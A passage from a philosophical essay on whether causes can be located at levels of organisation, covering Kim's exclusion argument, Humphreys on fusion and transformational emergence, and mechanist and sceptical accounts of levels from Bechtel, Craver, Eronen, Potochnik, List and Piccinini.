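While Wimsatt was describing how levels blur, philosophers of mind mostly took levels for granted and asked whether anything above the lowest one can be a cause. Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for doubting this, in papers published from 1989 onward. He argued against *nonreductive materialism*, the view that everything consists of matter but that some properties, such as being in pain, are not identical with any physical property. Kim's *Making Sense of Emergence* counts emergentism as a form of this view. Emergentists hold that a complex system made only of material particles can have genuinely new properties, which nobody could predict or explain from the properties of the particles.

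### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose a woman has a headache and reaches for an aspirin. Her pain is the higher-level property, and a certain state of her neurons is the lower-level one. The argument has four premises:

1. *Dependence*: she is in pain because her neurons are in that state, and anyone whose neurons were in the same state would be in pain too.
2. *Distinctness*: the pain is not identical with the neural state, since other neural states could also produce pain.
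3. *Sufficiency*: the neural state is enough to make her arm move.
4. *No overdetermination*: the movement does not have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets strike at the same instant.

It follows that the pain does not cause the movement. The neural state is already enough to cause it, so counting the pain as a second sufficient cause would make the movement like a death from two bullets, each enough to kill. Such coincidences happen, but it is hard to believe that one happens every time someone takes an aspirin. The pain looked like a cause because it depends on the neural state and is always present when that state is. Philosophers call a property that accompanies causes without being one *epiphenomenal*.

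McLaughlin, in the anthology *Emergence*, separates two meanings of "depends" behind the technical term *supervenience*. One is that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The other, which the argument above uses, is that having a mental property requires having some physical property that suffices for it. Neither makes the physical property a *cause* of the mental one. If it did, the pain could be a link in the causal chain from neurons to arm, and the neural state would act through the pain instead of excluding it. Philosophers have not agreed on one kind of dependence. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, lists part-whole determination, causal connection and functional realisation among the candidates, and notes that accounts of emergence often rest on incompatible ones.

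A materialist can escape the argument by giving up distinctness, and Kim favoured this for mental properties definable by what they do. Those who keep distinctness face a second argument, which Kim published in 1992. Suppose the pain causes only another mental state, such as a decision to see a doctor. That decision depends on a neural state of its own. Kim held that one can bring about a dependent property only by bringing about what it depends on, so the pain must have caused the decision by causing that neural state. All mental causation therefore involves downward causation, which the exclusion argument rules out. Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, call this the principal charge against emergentist accounts of mind, and they try to answer it without reducing mental properties to physical ones.

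The ban on overdetermination is less persuasive on a difference-making account of causation, because nobody can remove the pain and leave that neural state exactly as it was, whereas either of two bullets can be removed without the other.

### From minds to every level

The exclusion argument does not depend on anything specific to minds. In *How Properties Emerge*, Humphreys (1997) applies it to other sciences. If physical events exclude mental ones, then by the same reasoning the events of particle physics exclude those of chemistry and biology. Corrosion then could not make an aircraft wing fail, and a growing tree could not change the temperature of the soil beneath it. Every causal claim physicists now make would also be false, unless they have already found some of the most fundamental properties.

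Kim denied that the argument spreads this far. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) he pointed out that a table with a mass of ten kilograms has causal powers that none of its particles has. He held that exclusion applies between two properties of the *same* thing, such as a person's pain and the state of that person's brain, and not between a whole and its parts. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the table and its particles, but it still applies to the size of a rabbit population. That size and the exact arrangement of the rabbits are both properties of the population, and the arrangement fixes the size and, together with the wolves, suffices for the hunts that follow.

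To show what the argument assumes about levels, Humphreys writes out a general version. He starts from a formulation by Stephen Yablo, who thought the simple argument unsound. He then assumes a series of levels *L*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with the most fundamental physical properties at level 0, at least one level for each of the special sciences, and no level reducible to a lower one. The premises become:

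- *Exclusion*: if an event *x* suffices to cause *y*, then no other event is causally relevant to *y*, unless it causes *x* or *x* causes it.
- *Determinism at level 0*: every event at level 0 has a sufficient cause at level 0.
- *Pluralism*: an event at level 0 is always distinct from an event at any higher level.

The exclusion premise needs its "unless" clause because of cases like a row of dominoes. The fall of the first domino suffices for the fall of the tenth, but this doesn't make the fifth irrelevant. Humphreys confines determinism to level 0 because the first living thing must have had causes that were not alive, so not every biological event has a sufficient biological cause. (Current physics suggests that even level 0 involves chance, and he explains how to restate the premise to allow for that.)

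These premises yield a weaker conclusion than the original argument. A higher-level event cannot affect level 0 if it has no causal connection to any earlier event there, but a chain of causes may start at level 0, pass through a higher level and come back down. The higher-level event in such a chain must come between two lower-level ones in time, and its own lower-level base must no longer exist when it occurs. The exclusion premise still rules out the woman's pain, because the pain is simultaneous with her neural state and neither causes the other.

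The premises rely on levels to different degrees. Exclusion and the ban on overdetermination do not mention them. Dependence requires that the pain depend on the neurons and not the reverse, but it does not require a boundary between levels. Sufficiency does require a boundary, because it depends on what counts as part of the lower domain. If "physical" covers everything a brain does, the pain may itself be physical, and then nothing excludes it. If the word covers only fundamental particles, the argument threatens to exclude neurons as well as pains. Humphreys complains that philosophers leave the word unacceptably vague.

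Pluralism requires the strongest assumption, that a difference of level is enough to make two events distinct. Humphreys relies on it because a pain and its neural state occupy the same place at the same time, so he cannot tell them apart by location. The headache version avoids this assumption by basing distinctness on multiple realisability.

### Fusion

Humphreys' own answer to Kim is that some lower-level properties stop existing when a higher-level one appears. Only one candidate for the cause is then left. He writes

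$$P^i_m(x^i_r)(t_1)$$

for the fact that a certain thing, *x<sub>r</sub>*, has a certain property, *P<sub>m</sub>*, at time *t*<sub>1</sub>. The superscript *i* gives the level. Such a fact is a *property instance*: this apple's redness now, as opposed to redness in general. An asterisk stands for *fusion*:

$$[P^i_m(x^i_r)(t_1) * P^i_n(x^i_s)(t_1)] = [P^i_m * P^i_n][(x^i_r)+(x^i_s)](t_1')$$

On the left, two things each have a property at *t*<sub>1</sub>. On the right, at the slightly later time *t*<sub>1</sub>′, the pair jointly has one instance of a property at level *i* + 1. The plus sign shows that the two things usually survive as individuals, although their separate property instances do not. Humphreys insists that fusion is a physical process, unlike joining two descriptions with "and" or putting two items in a set, but it need not be a causal interaction.

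By definition, a fused instance has effects that are not the separate effects of the original instances taken together, and the originals no longer exist within it. They "used up" some of their causal powers in forming the whole. Humphreys contrasts fusion with supervenience, as in the ceiling of King's College chapel in Cambridge, where the carved panelling exists at the same time as the beauty that depends on it. In fusion, the base is gone by the time the new property exists. If the two original instances were the only ones at level *i*, nothing would remain at that level at *t*<sub>1</sub>′ for the fused instance to supervene on. Supervenience on the earlier instances would look like ordinary causation, since it would be a relation in which earlier events bring about later ones.

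Two instances at level *i* can then fuse into one at level *i* + 1. That instance causes another at level *i* + 1, which may later split into two instances at level *i*. The first pair does not directly cause the last pair. The exclusion argument fails here because no lower-level instance is present to compete with the fused one as a cause. Kim's second argument fails because one higher-level instance can turn directly into another, and no base has to be assembled for it first.

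Humphreys accepts that this view means giving up the idea that the lower level is causally closed. He says one can still hold that earlier events at level *i* determine all later events at that level, though often through events at higher levels.

### An entangled pair

For a real case, Humphreys turns to quantum entanglement, in which two particles have a joint state that no description of each particle alone can capture. A standard textbook pair, which is not his own example, shows why this matters. Let an arrow stand for an electron's spin, measured along the vertical, and consider two possible states of two electrons:

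$$A = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle - |\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle\big) \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle + |\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle\big)$$

In both states, measuring either electron alone along any direction gives each of the two possible results half the time, so no measurement on one electron can tell *A* from *B*. But if someone measures both electrons along the same horizontal direction, the results are always opposite in *A* and always the same in *B*. The pairs are therefore in different states even though the individual electrons are in identical ones, which supervenience forbids. The state of the whole fixes the states of the parts, but not the other way round.

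Humphreys grants that physicists and philosophers disagree about what quantum theory describes. He gives more weight to the directly observable, large-scale effects of entangled states, such as superconductivity and the frictionless flow of liquid helium. He also concedes that better knowledge could show an apparent fusion to be an illusion.

Entanglement is a strong example of fusion, but brains and ecosystems are very different. A rabbit still exists after it joins a population, and neurons keep firing while their owner is in pain. Two causes can also lack separate shares in an effect without having fused. In the predator-prey model, the number of rabbits eaten per season is the product *bRW*, so the 200 deaths cannot be divided into those due to the rabbits and those due to the wolves, yet both populations still exist. Humphreys leaves it to science to discover whether fusion occurs anywhere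 else, and tells readers who want to know about minds to be patient.

### What Humphreys wrote about level boundaries

Humphreys uses numbered levels throughout his argument, but he takes the series from his opponents and lets readers draw it however they like. He calls the assumption of a discrete hierarchy "seriously misleading and probably false". Structures may fall into a definite order of complexity, he says, but their interactions are probably so entangled (in the everyday sense) that "any separation into levels will be quite arbitrary". Later in the paper he adds that each layer of the world is "(probably) only arbitrarily separable" from the layers beneath it.

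Humphreys therefore makes the claim himself, and it is broad. "Any separation" covers every way of drawing the boundaries, and he applies it to structures from elementary physics up to astrophysics and neurophysiology. But he hedges it both times, and his only argument is the remark about interactions, which resembles Wimsatt's reason for expecting levels to blur. He does not say that causes lack a level, and in the same paper he places causes at level *i* or *i* + 1 without difficulty. Writers on neural networks sometimes cite him on other subjects. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, cite him on how hard computer simulations are to follow.

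One reason to take the claim seriously is that people who speak of levels disagree about what separates them. Macdonald and Macdonald describe two traditions. In one, things at a higher level are larger and contain the smaller things at lower levels. In the other, a new level begins where a new type of property appears, as vitalists thought happened with life. Some social theorists reject the separation altogether because, they argue, one cannot say what a person is without mentioning the society around them. Being in debt, for instance, is a property of one person that depends on other people and their institutions.

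Even if levels are arbitrary, emergence need not depend on how they are drawn. In another 1997 paper, which Science 2.0 summarises, Humphreys lists six marks of emergence but does not require all of them. One is that nothing at a lower level could have the property, which does depend on how the levels are drawn. He finds two others in entanglement, where the property results from an essential interaction and belongs to the whole system, and these hold however the levels are drawn. For superconductivity, he adds that the property is new, different in quality and subject to different laws.

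### Hills, mountains and causes

The line between hills and mountains suggests that there can be a fact about the level of a cause even if the boundary between levels is arbitrary. Suppose a country's mapmakers call every summit above 600 metres a mountain and every lower one a hill. They could just as well have chosen 500 or 650. Everest is a mountain on any of these choices. A summit of 620 metres is a mountain if the line is at 600 and a hill if it is at 650, but its height stays the same, and once the mapmakers have fixed the line, there is a fact about which side it is on.

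Causes can be like the summit of 620 metres, where people agree on the measurement but disagree about the label. A drug might stop a tremor by blocking a channel in the membrane of certain nerve cells. One textbook may treat the channel as part of the molecular level and another as part of the cellular level. Either way, the drug acts on the channel, which is smaller and simpler than the circuit that produces the tremor.

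The comparison works because summits have heights, even if mapmakers disagree about where to divide the scale. Humphreys likewise allows that structures may have a definite order of complexity. In Wimsatt's overlapping perspectives, however, neither the pancreas nor the system that regulates blood sugar is lower than the other, so moving a boundary would not help. To conclude that a cause has no level, one has to show that no such ordering exists, not just that a boundary is arbitrary. Even then, the cause may have a definite place in the system. A doctor can know exactly which cells have died without ranking the pancreas against blood-sugar regulation.

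Arbitrary boundaries weaken the generalised exclusion argument. If two events are distinct because they are at different levels, redrawing the levels could turn them into one event. Whether the woman's pain moved her arm would then depend on how a philosopher had divided the sciences into levels. Nobody should accept that, so a defender of the generalised argument needs another reason to count the events as distinct. The original argument already has one, multiple realisability, so arbitrary boundaries don't affect it.

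### Emergence as change over time

In later work, above all the book *Emergence* (2016), Humphreys moved away from levels and argued against *generative atomism*. According to Yates's (2018) review of the book, also titled *Emergence*, generative atomists hold that a system's properties follow entirely from its atoms and the fundamental laws that govern them in isolation. An "atom" is whatever a theory treats as indivisible. A person is an atom for everyday psychology, because no part of a person has beliefs. Generative atomists also assume that atoms never change their essential properties, and Humphreys attacks this assumption. He calls the alternative *transformational emergence*, and fusion becomes an extreme case of it, in which two atoms lose even their separate identities.

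In *Transformational Emergence*, Humphreys explains a mob's violence by how its members change over time. Reasonable people gather, affect one another for an hour or two, and become people who behave unreasonably. The mob's violence then follows from its members' behaviour, provided we describe them as they have become. The usual account places the mob on a higher level than its members, attributes the violence to the group as a whole, and holds that the group somehow acts down on the individuals. Humphreys's account needs no separate group level, and therefore no downward causation.

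This is a useful warning for anyone explaining a whole by its parts, because the parts studied in isolation may be the wrong ones. It also resembles unrolling a cycle by dating its arrows. But it leaves open whether a macro-variable can be a cause. If twice as many people would have frightened off the police, the size of the crowd made a difference, but we cannot tell from each member's change of character whether to count that size as a further cause.

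Humphreys offers the mob only as an illustration, since neuroscience may one day explain both the calm and the violent behaviour. He relies instead on the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which he describes in *The Origin of the Universe Argument*. A muon lasts about two millionths of a second and then usually turns into an electron and two neutrinos. On the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, a muon has no parts, so the new particles cannot already have been inside it. They arise from the muon, exist independently of it and have different properties. But they have no parts either, so nothing has moved up or down a level. Humphreys calls this a change of *domain*.

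The decay also obeys conservation laws. Physicists give the muon and its neutrino a muon number of 1, the electron an electron number of 1, and the other neutrino, which is strictly an antineutrino, an electron number of −1. The total muon number is therefore 1 before and after the decay, and the total electron number is 0 before and 1 − 1 = 0 after. Humphreys takes such laws to show that this kind of emergence has an explanation. In the older kind, by contrast, a mental property simply accompanies a physical one and nobody can say why.

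### Yates's criticism

Yates doubts that Humphreys has removed the mystery from emergence. Early emergentists said that we must accept the link between a physical state and a new property with "natural piety", as a fact without explanation. Humphreys claims to need no such piety, but he also refuses to count the mob as truly emergent if a deeper science explains how its members change. Yates argues that true emergence then requires a transformation that nothing deeper explains, so we have to accept the transformation itself as a brute fact.

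Humphreys can reply that explaining something by laws is different from explaining it by its parts. Physicists explain a muon's decay by laws, even though they cannot explain it by parts. Those laws may be brute, but so are the fundamental laws in anyone's account, including a reductionist's. I do not think this answers Yates completely.

It works for the muon, because physics routinely deals with laws about how particles change over time. It would not work for a mob whose members changed for no reason neuroscience could ever find, and "piety" is the right word in that case.

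The muon example also depends on the Standard Model being the final theory. Yates notes that many physicists regard the model as an approximation to a deeper theory, and suspects that brute transformations like this one are part of the reason. If a deeper theory explained the decay, the example would fail as the mob example did. Humphreys makes his claim conditional on the Standard Model, so this objection limits his example without refuting it.

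Yates's best objection is that it is unclear what is special about this kind of emergence. Humphreys looks for novelty, autonomy and holism, but he also finds all three in patterns produced by simple computer models, where the rules fully determine the outcome even though nobody can deduce it in advance. Iron magnets raise the same difficulty. Below a critical temperature, the tiny magnets inside the metal line up, and the whole piece stays magnetised with no outside field. This seems to come entirely from local interactions between unchanging parts, yet the magnetism looks as new and as causally important as anything in the muon case. Yates cannot tell whether Humphreys counts it as emergent in the full sense. Humphreys would reply that emergence comes in several kinds and no single account will cover them, which is reasonable but does not explain what the full sense adds.

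Yates also asks why Humphreys does not make emergence relative to a theory. The mob would then be emergent relative to everyday psychology and reducible relative to neuroscience. The level of a cause could similarly be relative to a choice of variables, and it would be definite once someone had fixed them.

### Emergence at a single time, and convolutional networks

By the time of the book, Humphreys had come to doubt that anything emerges from something else that exists at the same moment. He explains why in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, an essay in a Brains Blog series on the book. Whatever is emergent, he argues, must emerge *from* something. A later thing can come out of an earlier one, but it is unclear how one property could come out of another that is present at the same time. In a comment below the essay, he agrees with the sceptics that there are no such cases in the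 world itself, though he thinks it is too early to judge consciousness. He admits that this goes a little further than his arguments allow. His view fits the 1997 paper, in which the fused instance already came later than the instances that formed it.

Humphreys does accept emergence at a single time in two weaker senses. *Inferential* emergence concerns what we can derive, and *conceptual* emergence occurs when we need new concepts to understand or describe something. He tests the conceptual kind on convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small calculation at every position in a picture. He says that such a network has "the diachronic equivalent of levels". Its layers are not themselves levels, but each depends on the one before, uses a new kind of representation, and can seem to stand on its own.

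The representations inside such a network are hard to read. Humphreys compares them to a sinogram, a medical scanner's raw record, which means little to most people until a mathematical transformation turns it into a picture of the body. Researchers have similarly mapped the activity of layers in convolutional networks back onto pixels, and found that the first layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges.

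In a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, for example, a unit that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which marks the edge. Another unit can mark horizontal edges in the same way. A unit in the next layer can add the two results at one place, subtract 1, and replace a negative total with zero. It is active only where both edges are present, so it detects corners. Anyone who understands the edge units can work out what the corner unit does.

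Humphreys calls this *compositionality* and takes it as evidence against emergence, since the new representations are built from the old ones in a way we can follow. That is fair for edges and corners, but it is weaker evidence about the later layers of a large network, where the combinations are far harder to describe. He also raises the possibility that the readable pictures are artefacts of the method that produces them. He notes that covering part of an object can make a network fail suddenly where a person would not, which suggests that the network combines parts of an image less stably than we combine the meanings of words. Even a complete failure of compositionality, he adds, would not be enough to show emergence.

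## 1993 to 2021: mechanists and sceptics on whether levels exist

Humphreys's corner detector is easy to explain because each of its units has its own task. Scientists usually hope that a complex system can be divided in this way, and the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined that hope in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They described two research strategies that tend to go together. *Decomposition* divides what a system does into simpler tasks. *Localisation*, in their sense, assigns each task to a particular part.

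The study of fermentation illustrates both strategies. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited the process to a single enzyme, zymase. Later biochemists found about a dozen enzymes, each of which carries out one step and passes its product on. This better decomposition corrected Buchner's overly simple localisation. Some early steps also need a substance that later steps produce, so studying each enzyme in isolation was not enough.

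Both strategies rely on near-decomposability. They fail when the parts depend on one another so heavily that no part has a task of its own. Bechtel and Richardson's example was the connectionist network, in which every unit does the same simple kind of sum and the pattern of connections determines what the network as a whole does.

A tiny network, not taken from their work, illustrates the difficulty. One unit has four inputs with weights 3, 5, 1 and 3, and it has learned the right answer to three input patterns.

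| Input pattern | Answer | Answer with the second weight set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 7 |
| B: 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | −1 |
| C: 1, −1, 1, −1 | −4 | 1 |

Removing the second weight makes all three answers off by 5, and removing the first makes them off by 3. No single weight stores the answer to B, so localisation fails if the parts are individual weights. But lowering the first two weights by 1 and raising the other two by 1 drops the answer to B to 0 and leaves the answers to A and C unchanged. So the memory of B is located in a pattern across all four weights. Researchers who experiment on trained networks today face the same choice of what to count as a part.

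Bechtel and Richardson hold that whether a cause can be placed inside a system depends on how the system is organised. Where no part has its own task, the only correct answer to "which part did it?" may be the whole system. But a failed search might only mean that someone looked for the wrong kind of part.

### Levels of mechanisms

Carl Craver wanted a notion of level for systems that can be divided into parts. In *Parts and wholes*, a section of *Levels*, he uses "mechanism" for any set of parts organised so that together they do something none of them does alone. Two crossed toothpicks qualify, because together they can act as a lever. One thing is at a lower *level of mechanisms* than another if and only if it is a component of the other, meaning a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does.

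His main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. The hippocampus, a region of the brain, helps by forming a map of the maze. It does so partly because connections between its cells grow stronger, a process called long-term potentiation, which depends on certain receptors in the cell membrane. Each of these activities is a component of the one before it, so the example has four levels.

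A part of a system is a component of an activity only if it contributes to that activity. A pool player's arm muscles contribute to his shot, but his hair does not, though it is also part of him. Likewise, a cell in the hippocampus can be a component of some of the hippocampus's activities and not of others. One therefore has to name an activity before asking what its components are.

Levels of this kind are local to a mechanism, so most pairs of things stand in no level relation. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampus, but it is not at a lower level than a kidney, because it contributes nothing to what the kidney does. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, add that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses. Two things share a level only in the weak sense that both are components of one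 mechanism and neither is a component of the other.

Craver therefore disagrees with Wimsatt, who described levels as peaks of regularity along a scale of size. Craver objects that ordering things by size is different from ordering them by composition, since large animals are not made of small ones. Things of very different sizes also readily affect each other, as when a planet holds molecules in its atmosphere or a five-millimetre louse clings to a thirteen-metre whale. Nobody has tested whether regularities cluster at certain sizes, and it is unclear how to do so. Things between Wimsatt's peaks may simply be hard for humans to predict, and Craver sees no reason why human abilities should mark divisions in nature.

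The louse example is weaker evidence than it looks, since Wimsatt claimed only that most causes act between things of similar size. Craver accepts that this is an empirical hypothesis and that, if true, it would need an explanation. Povich and Craver suggest that a researcher who divides a nearly decomposable system at its weak links will find predictable units. On this view, the pattern is explained by near-decomposability, and size merely correlates with that.

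Craver also gives a deflationary reading of thickets. In *Levels of sciences and theories*, another section of the same essay, he grants that the biological sciences are "undeniably thicket-like", but he treats this as a fact about the sciences, whose fields and theories overlap because many researchers study the same mechanisms with different tools. He treats dense feedback similarly. When a mechanism has too many interacting parts, we cannot follow how a change in one spreads, but he attributes this to our own limits and considers the organisation no more mysterious than that of the toothpicks.

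That is probably true of many puzzling systems, but not of all. In the four-room building with *e* equal to *a*, we can follow every change and still find no natural pairs. Povich and Craver allow for such cases, since they accept that a regular network of simple nodes has no nearly decomposable structure between the nodes and the whole. The building would then have two levels of mechanisms, the rooms and the whole building, and the pairs would not form a third.

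In a multiply connected system, the level of a cause therefore depends on the activity one wants to explain, and may differ for each of the system's overlapping activities. If the activity is the control of blood sugar, the insulin-producing cells are at a lower level because they are components of it. The pancreas as a whole and the blood-sugar system still cannot be ordered by level, as in Wimsatt's account.

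### Top-down causation without top-down causes

In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) apply the same account to downward causation. They assume that higher-level causes exist and that lower-level mechanisms explain all of them. They therefore leave Kim's exclusion argument unanswered and ask the narrower question of whether a whole can act on its own parts.

Craver and Bechtel think that a mechanism and its components do not cause changes in each other, mainly because causes and effects should be separate things. Speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half, because the first half is part of the sentence, and components are likewise part of their mechanism. The influence also runs both ways, unlike in ordinary causation. A virus causes spots on the skin and not the reverse, whereas a change in a mechanism is always a change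 in some of its parts, and a change in a working part is also a change in the mechanism. Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments are not decisive, because someone could adopt a looser concept of causation.

They contrast two ways a general could die. If a virus kills her, something small affects something large, but the virus is not one of her components, so this is ordinary causation. If a heart attack kills her, one of her components has failed. Her heart stops sending oxygen to her other organs, and they stop working. Her death consists of those failures, so they do not cause it.

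Their best case runs in the other direction. Hal starts a game of tennis, and soon his muscle cells are using more glucose. It seems that something the whole man does has changed the chemistry inside his cells. Craver and Bechtel trace the steps:

1. Playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals arriving at Hal's muscles.
2. The signals make the muscle cells contract, which uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and leaves ADP behind.
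3. The extra ADP lets the last reactions in the breakdown of glucose go ahead, and this frees the earlier reactions to proceed.
4. More glucose enters the pathway.

The first step is composition. The rest are causes and effects among Hal's components, and each takes time. Craver and Bechtel call the combination a *mechanistically mediated effect*. They don't object to people saying that the tennis changed the chemistry, as long as they understand this as shorthand.

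This treatment of Hal is convincing, and it fits the earlier method of unrolling a loop by dating its arrows. Craver and Bechtel are less clear about what they mean by calling the remaining causes "intralevel". If sharing a level means almost nothing in their account, the claim that all causation stays within a level amounts only to saying that nothing causes its own parts or the whole it belongs to. That much weaker claim is still enough to remove the mystery about Hal.

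A harder problem is to say which things are components. Under Craver's test, a part is a component if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. An animal's heart seems to pass this test for learning a maze, since stopping the heart ends the learning and running the maze speeds up the heart. Craver and Bechtel call such experiments only *prima facie* evidence, because a part that passes may be a background condition. In a densely connected system, many parts will pass. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics* (2016), Bechtel conceded that his joint paper with Craver had not said clearly enough when a set of things makes up a higher-level mechanism. He turned to network graphs to find modules, which are groups with many connections inside and few outside. This helps where there are modules, but in Wimsatt's thickets one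 would expect modules to be missing or to overlap.

So Craver and Bechtel replace the question "at which level is the cause?" with two others. They ask which events caused which later events, and what is made of what. The first question can have a definite answer even when everything in the system affects everything else, but the second has an answer only if we can tell the components from their surroundings.

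### Scale and composition without levels

Markus Eronen, a philosopher of science, thought the mechanists had given up so many claims about levels that the word "level" was no longer useful. As Potochnik reports his argument, Craver's definition distinguishes the level of a mechanism from those of its components and their subcomponents, but gives no way to compare the levels of components in different mechanisms, or even of two components in the same one. In *Levels of Organization: A Deflationary Account* (2015), Eronen proposed using composition and scale instead. On this view, if we say that a receptor is part of a cell and a few nanometres across, we add nothing by also placing it at "the molecular level".

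Povich and Craver reply that they have kept the part of the ordinary idea of levels that matters for explanation. Much of this disagreement is about the word "level", since both sides accept that things have parts and reject layers that run across all of nature. Eronen's proposal has a practical advantage, because composition and scale do not always correspond and separate words make this easier to notice. Someone who asks for the level of a cause in a tangled system would get one answer about its size or speed and another about the wholes it belongs to. The first answer is a point on a continuous scale, so it needs no boundary between levels.

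Potochnik goes further in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021), which lists six relations that people use to sort things into levels: composition, size, speed, membership of a mechanism, realisation and abstractness. These relations order things differently. An elephant and a particle of waste are both parts of one ecosystem, though they differ enormously in size. A sodium ion may be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water. A small process can also be slower than a large one. In an old lead water pipe, the solder in each joint creeps very slowly, but the whole system can fail in a moment.

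Potochnik argues that building levels on any single relation always produces *nests*, not levels. Composition places an ion inside an elephant, but it doesn't determine how the elephant's parts line up with the parts of anything else. If every part of a whole is one level down, the same ion changes level when it moves from the elephant to a glass. If instead wholes on one level must have the same kinds of parts, organs cannot be the level below animals, because many animals have no organs.

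The most useful example for locating causes comes from Potochnik's earlier work with McGill. The main influence on where a species spreads depends on the distance considered. Over a few metres it is mostly chance, over about a kilometre mostly interactions with other species, over tens or hundreds of kilometres the kinds of habitat the species prefers, and across a continent the climate. Potochnik points out that we identify these ranges of distance by first discovering which causes dominate in each. The ranges could be called levels, but they cannot guide the search for a cause, because that search has to come first.

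Some defenders of levels accept the vagueness and recommend the idea as a rough aid to research. Eronen himself did so in a 2018 paper with the philosopher Daniel Brooks, citing the practice of taking a system apart and relating the parts back to the whole. Potochnik answers that levels add nothing to this practice, which needs only parts and wholes. She also thinks that talk of levels misleads people into expecting local causes, when influences from outside a system often shape what happens within it. She suggests that scientists try thinking in terms of networks, or of open-ended lists of causes at many scales.

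Her argument against a single ladder of levels is strong. She presents her claim about how often distant influences matter as an impression, and she gives no count to support it, just as Wimsatt gave none for his thickets. She also sets a demanding standard by requiring a concept of levels to compare unrelated things, which Craver never attempts. On her view, a multiply connected system has many causes, and we can find them and say how large or fast they are. But there is no general answer to the question of what level they are at, because levels don't exist.

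### Descriptions and aspects

Christian List keeps levels but separates them from parts and wholes. List (2019), in *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological*, treats a level as a way of specifying how the world might be. What links two levels is a map, written

$$\sigma : L \to L',$$

which takes each possible state of the world as described at level *L* to the state it fixes at level *L*′. If such a map exists, *L*′ supervenes on *L*. Maps can be chained, so that if *L* fixes *L*′ and *L*′ fixes *L*″, then *L* fixes *L*″. Every level has a map to itself, and there is at most one map from any level to any other.

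Suppose that 1,000 rabbits live in two valleys. The most detailed description gives the position and age of every rabbit. One coarser description gives the number in each valley, say 600 and 400, and another gives the number of young and adult rabbits, say 300 and 700. The detailed description determines both, and either of them determines the total. But the numbers in the valleys do not determine the numbers of young and adults, or vice versa. Counting the total as a level, the four levels form a diamond, and neither of the two in the middle is higher than the other. List's own example is biology and geology. Physical facts presumably determine the facts of both, but neither science determines the facts of the other.

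Since List defines levels by facts, one thing can have properties at several levels. A computer has both physical and computational properties, and nobody needs to decide which level the computer is on. List allows his levels to be either mere descriptions or features of the world. In his account, anyone who takes a language at face value also accepts a set of possible worlds in which everything the language can express is either true or false.

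The levels can also differ in their dynamics. List notes that a system may be deterministic at one level and not at another. For example, a full physical description of a coin in the air includes its path, while a coarse description has only the outcomes heads and tails, each with a probability. Two people who disagree about whether a process involves chance may therefore both be right about their own level.

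List uses the framework to report the philosopher Ned Block's argument against Kim's exclusion principle. If there is no lowest level, and every cause depends on another cause beneath it, then a principle by which the lower cause always excludes the higher one implies that nothing causes anything. Block concludes that we should give up the exclusion principle, and List is sympathetic. Without that principle, a cause at one level need not compete with a cause at another, and the question of which level a cause belongs to can have several correct answers.

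List's definition handles systems in which several descriptions cut across each other well, but it is very permissive. All three ways of pairing the rooms in the four-room building count as levels, just as all three met Carroll and Parola's condition. The definition does not require a level to be useful for finding causes, so we need a further test for that.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of mechanisms, wanted to explain how a higher-level property can be a cause without duplicating the work of its parts. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, which introduces his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020), he argues that such a property is an *aspect* of the lower-level properties that realise it. Together, the parts of a ship do everything the ship does, but they also do things it doesn't, such as holding each other in place. What the ship does is therefore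 some of what its parts do, and it stays the same while many details of the parts change. Piccinini concludes that neither level is more fundamental, since an aspect is no more or less basic than the thing it is an aspect of.

Kim's argument treats a pain and its neural state as separate, competing causes. On Piccinini's view, they are more like a hammer and its weight, which neither compete to drive in a nail nor drive it in twice. He rejects both options in Kim's dilemma, holding that the higher-level property is neither identical with the lower-level one nor wholly distinct from it. He also denies that psychology can ignore neuroscience, because understanding a higher-level property requires knowing which aspect of the brain it is.

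The view suits the rabbit population, since its size is one aspect of how the animals are arranged. There is a single cause, and the question is which aspect of it made the difference. But the view requires an aspect that stays the same while the details vary, and in a tangled system this requirement may be met for one behaviour and not for another. In the small network above, raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the answers to A and B unchanged but moves the answer to C from −4 to −2. A property of the weights that explains the answers to A and B may therefore be useless for explaining the answer to C.

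### Partial organisation inside a thicket

*Levels of Organization in the Biological Sciences* (2021), a volume that Wimsatt edited with Daniel Brooks and James DiFrisco, covers several of these disputes. Its contributors include Eronen and Potochnik as well as defenders of levels. In Wimsatt's own reply, "Levels, Robustness, Emergence, and Heterogeneous Dynamics: Finding Partial Organization in Causal Thickets", the thicket is, as the subtitle indicates, a place where some order can still be found. This develops his 1994 remark that thickets can be orderly in places.

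A larger building illustrates the idea. It consists of the square of four rooms, with *e* and *a* both 1 per hour, and an annexe of two rooms that exchange heat with each other at the same rate. Heat passes between the square and the annexe through one well-insulated wall, at a rate of only 0.01 per hour. There is still no best way to pair the rooms of the square. Yet temperature differences within the square fade within a few hours, while the difference between the square and the annexe takes almost four days to halve. If the annexe is unusually warm a day after someone lit a stove, it makes sense to ask whether the stove was in the annexe or the square. If it was in the square, the question of which pair of rooms it warmed has no good answer.

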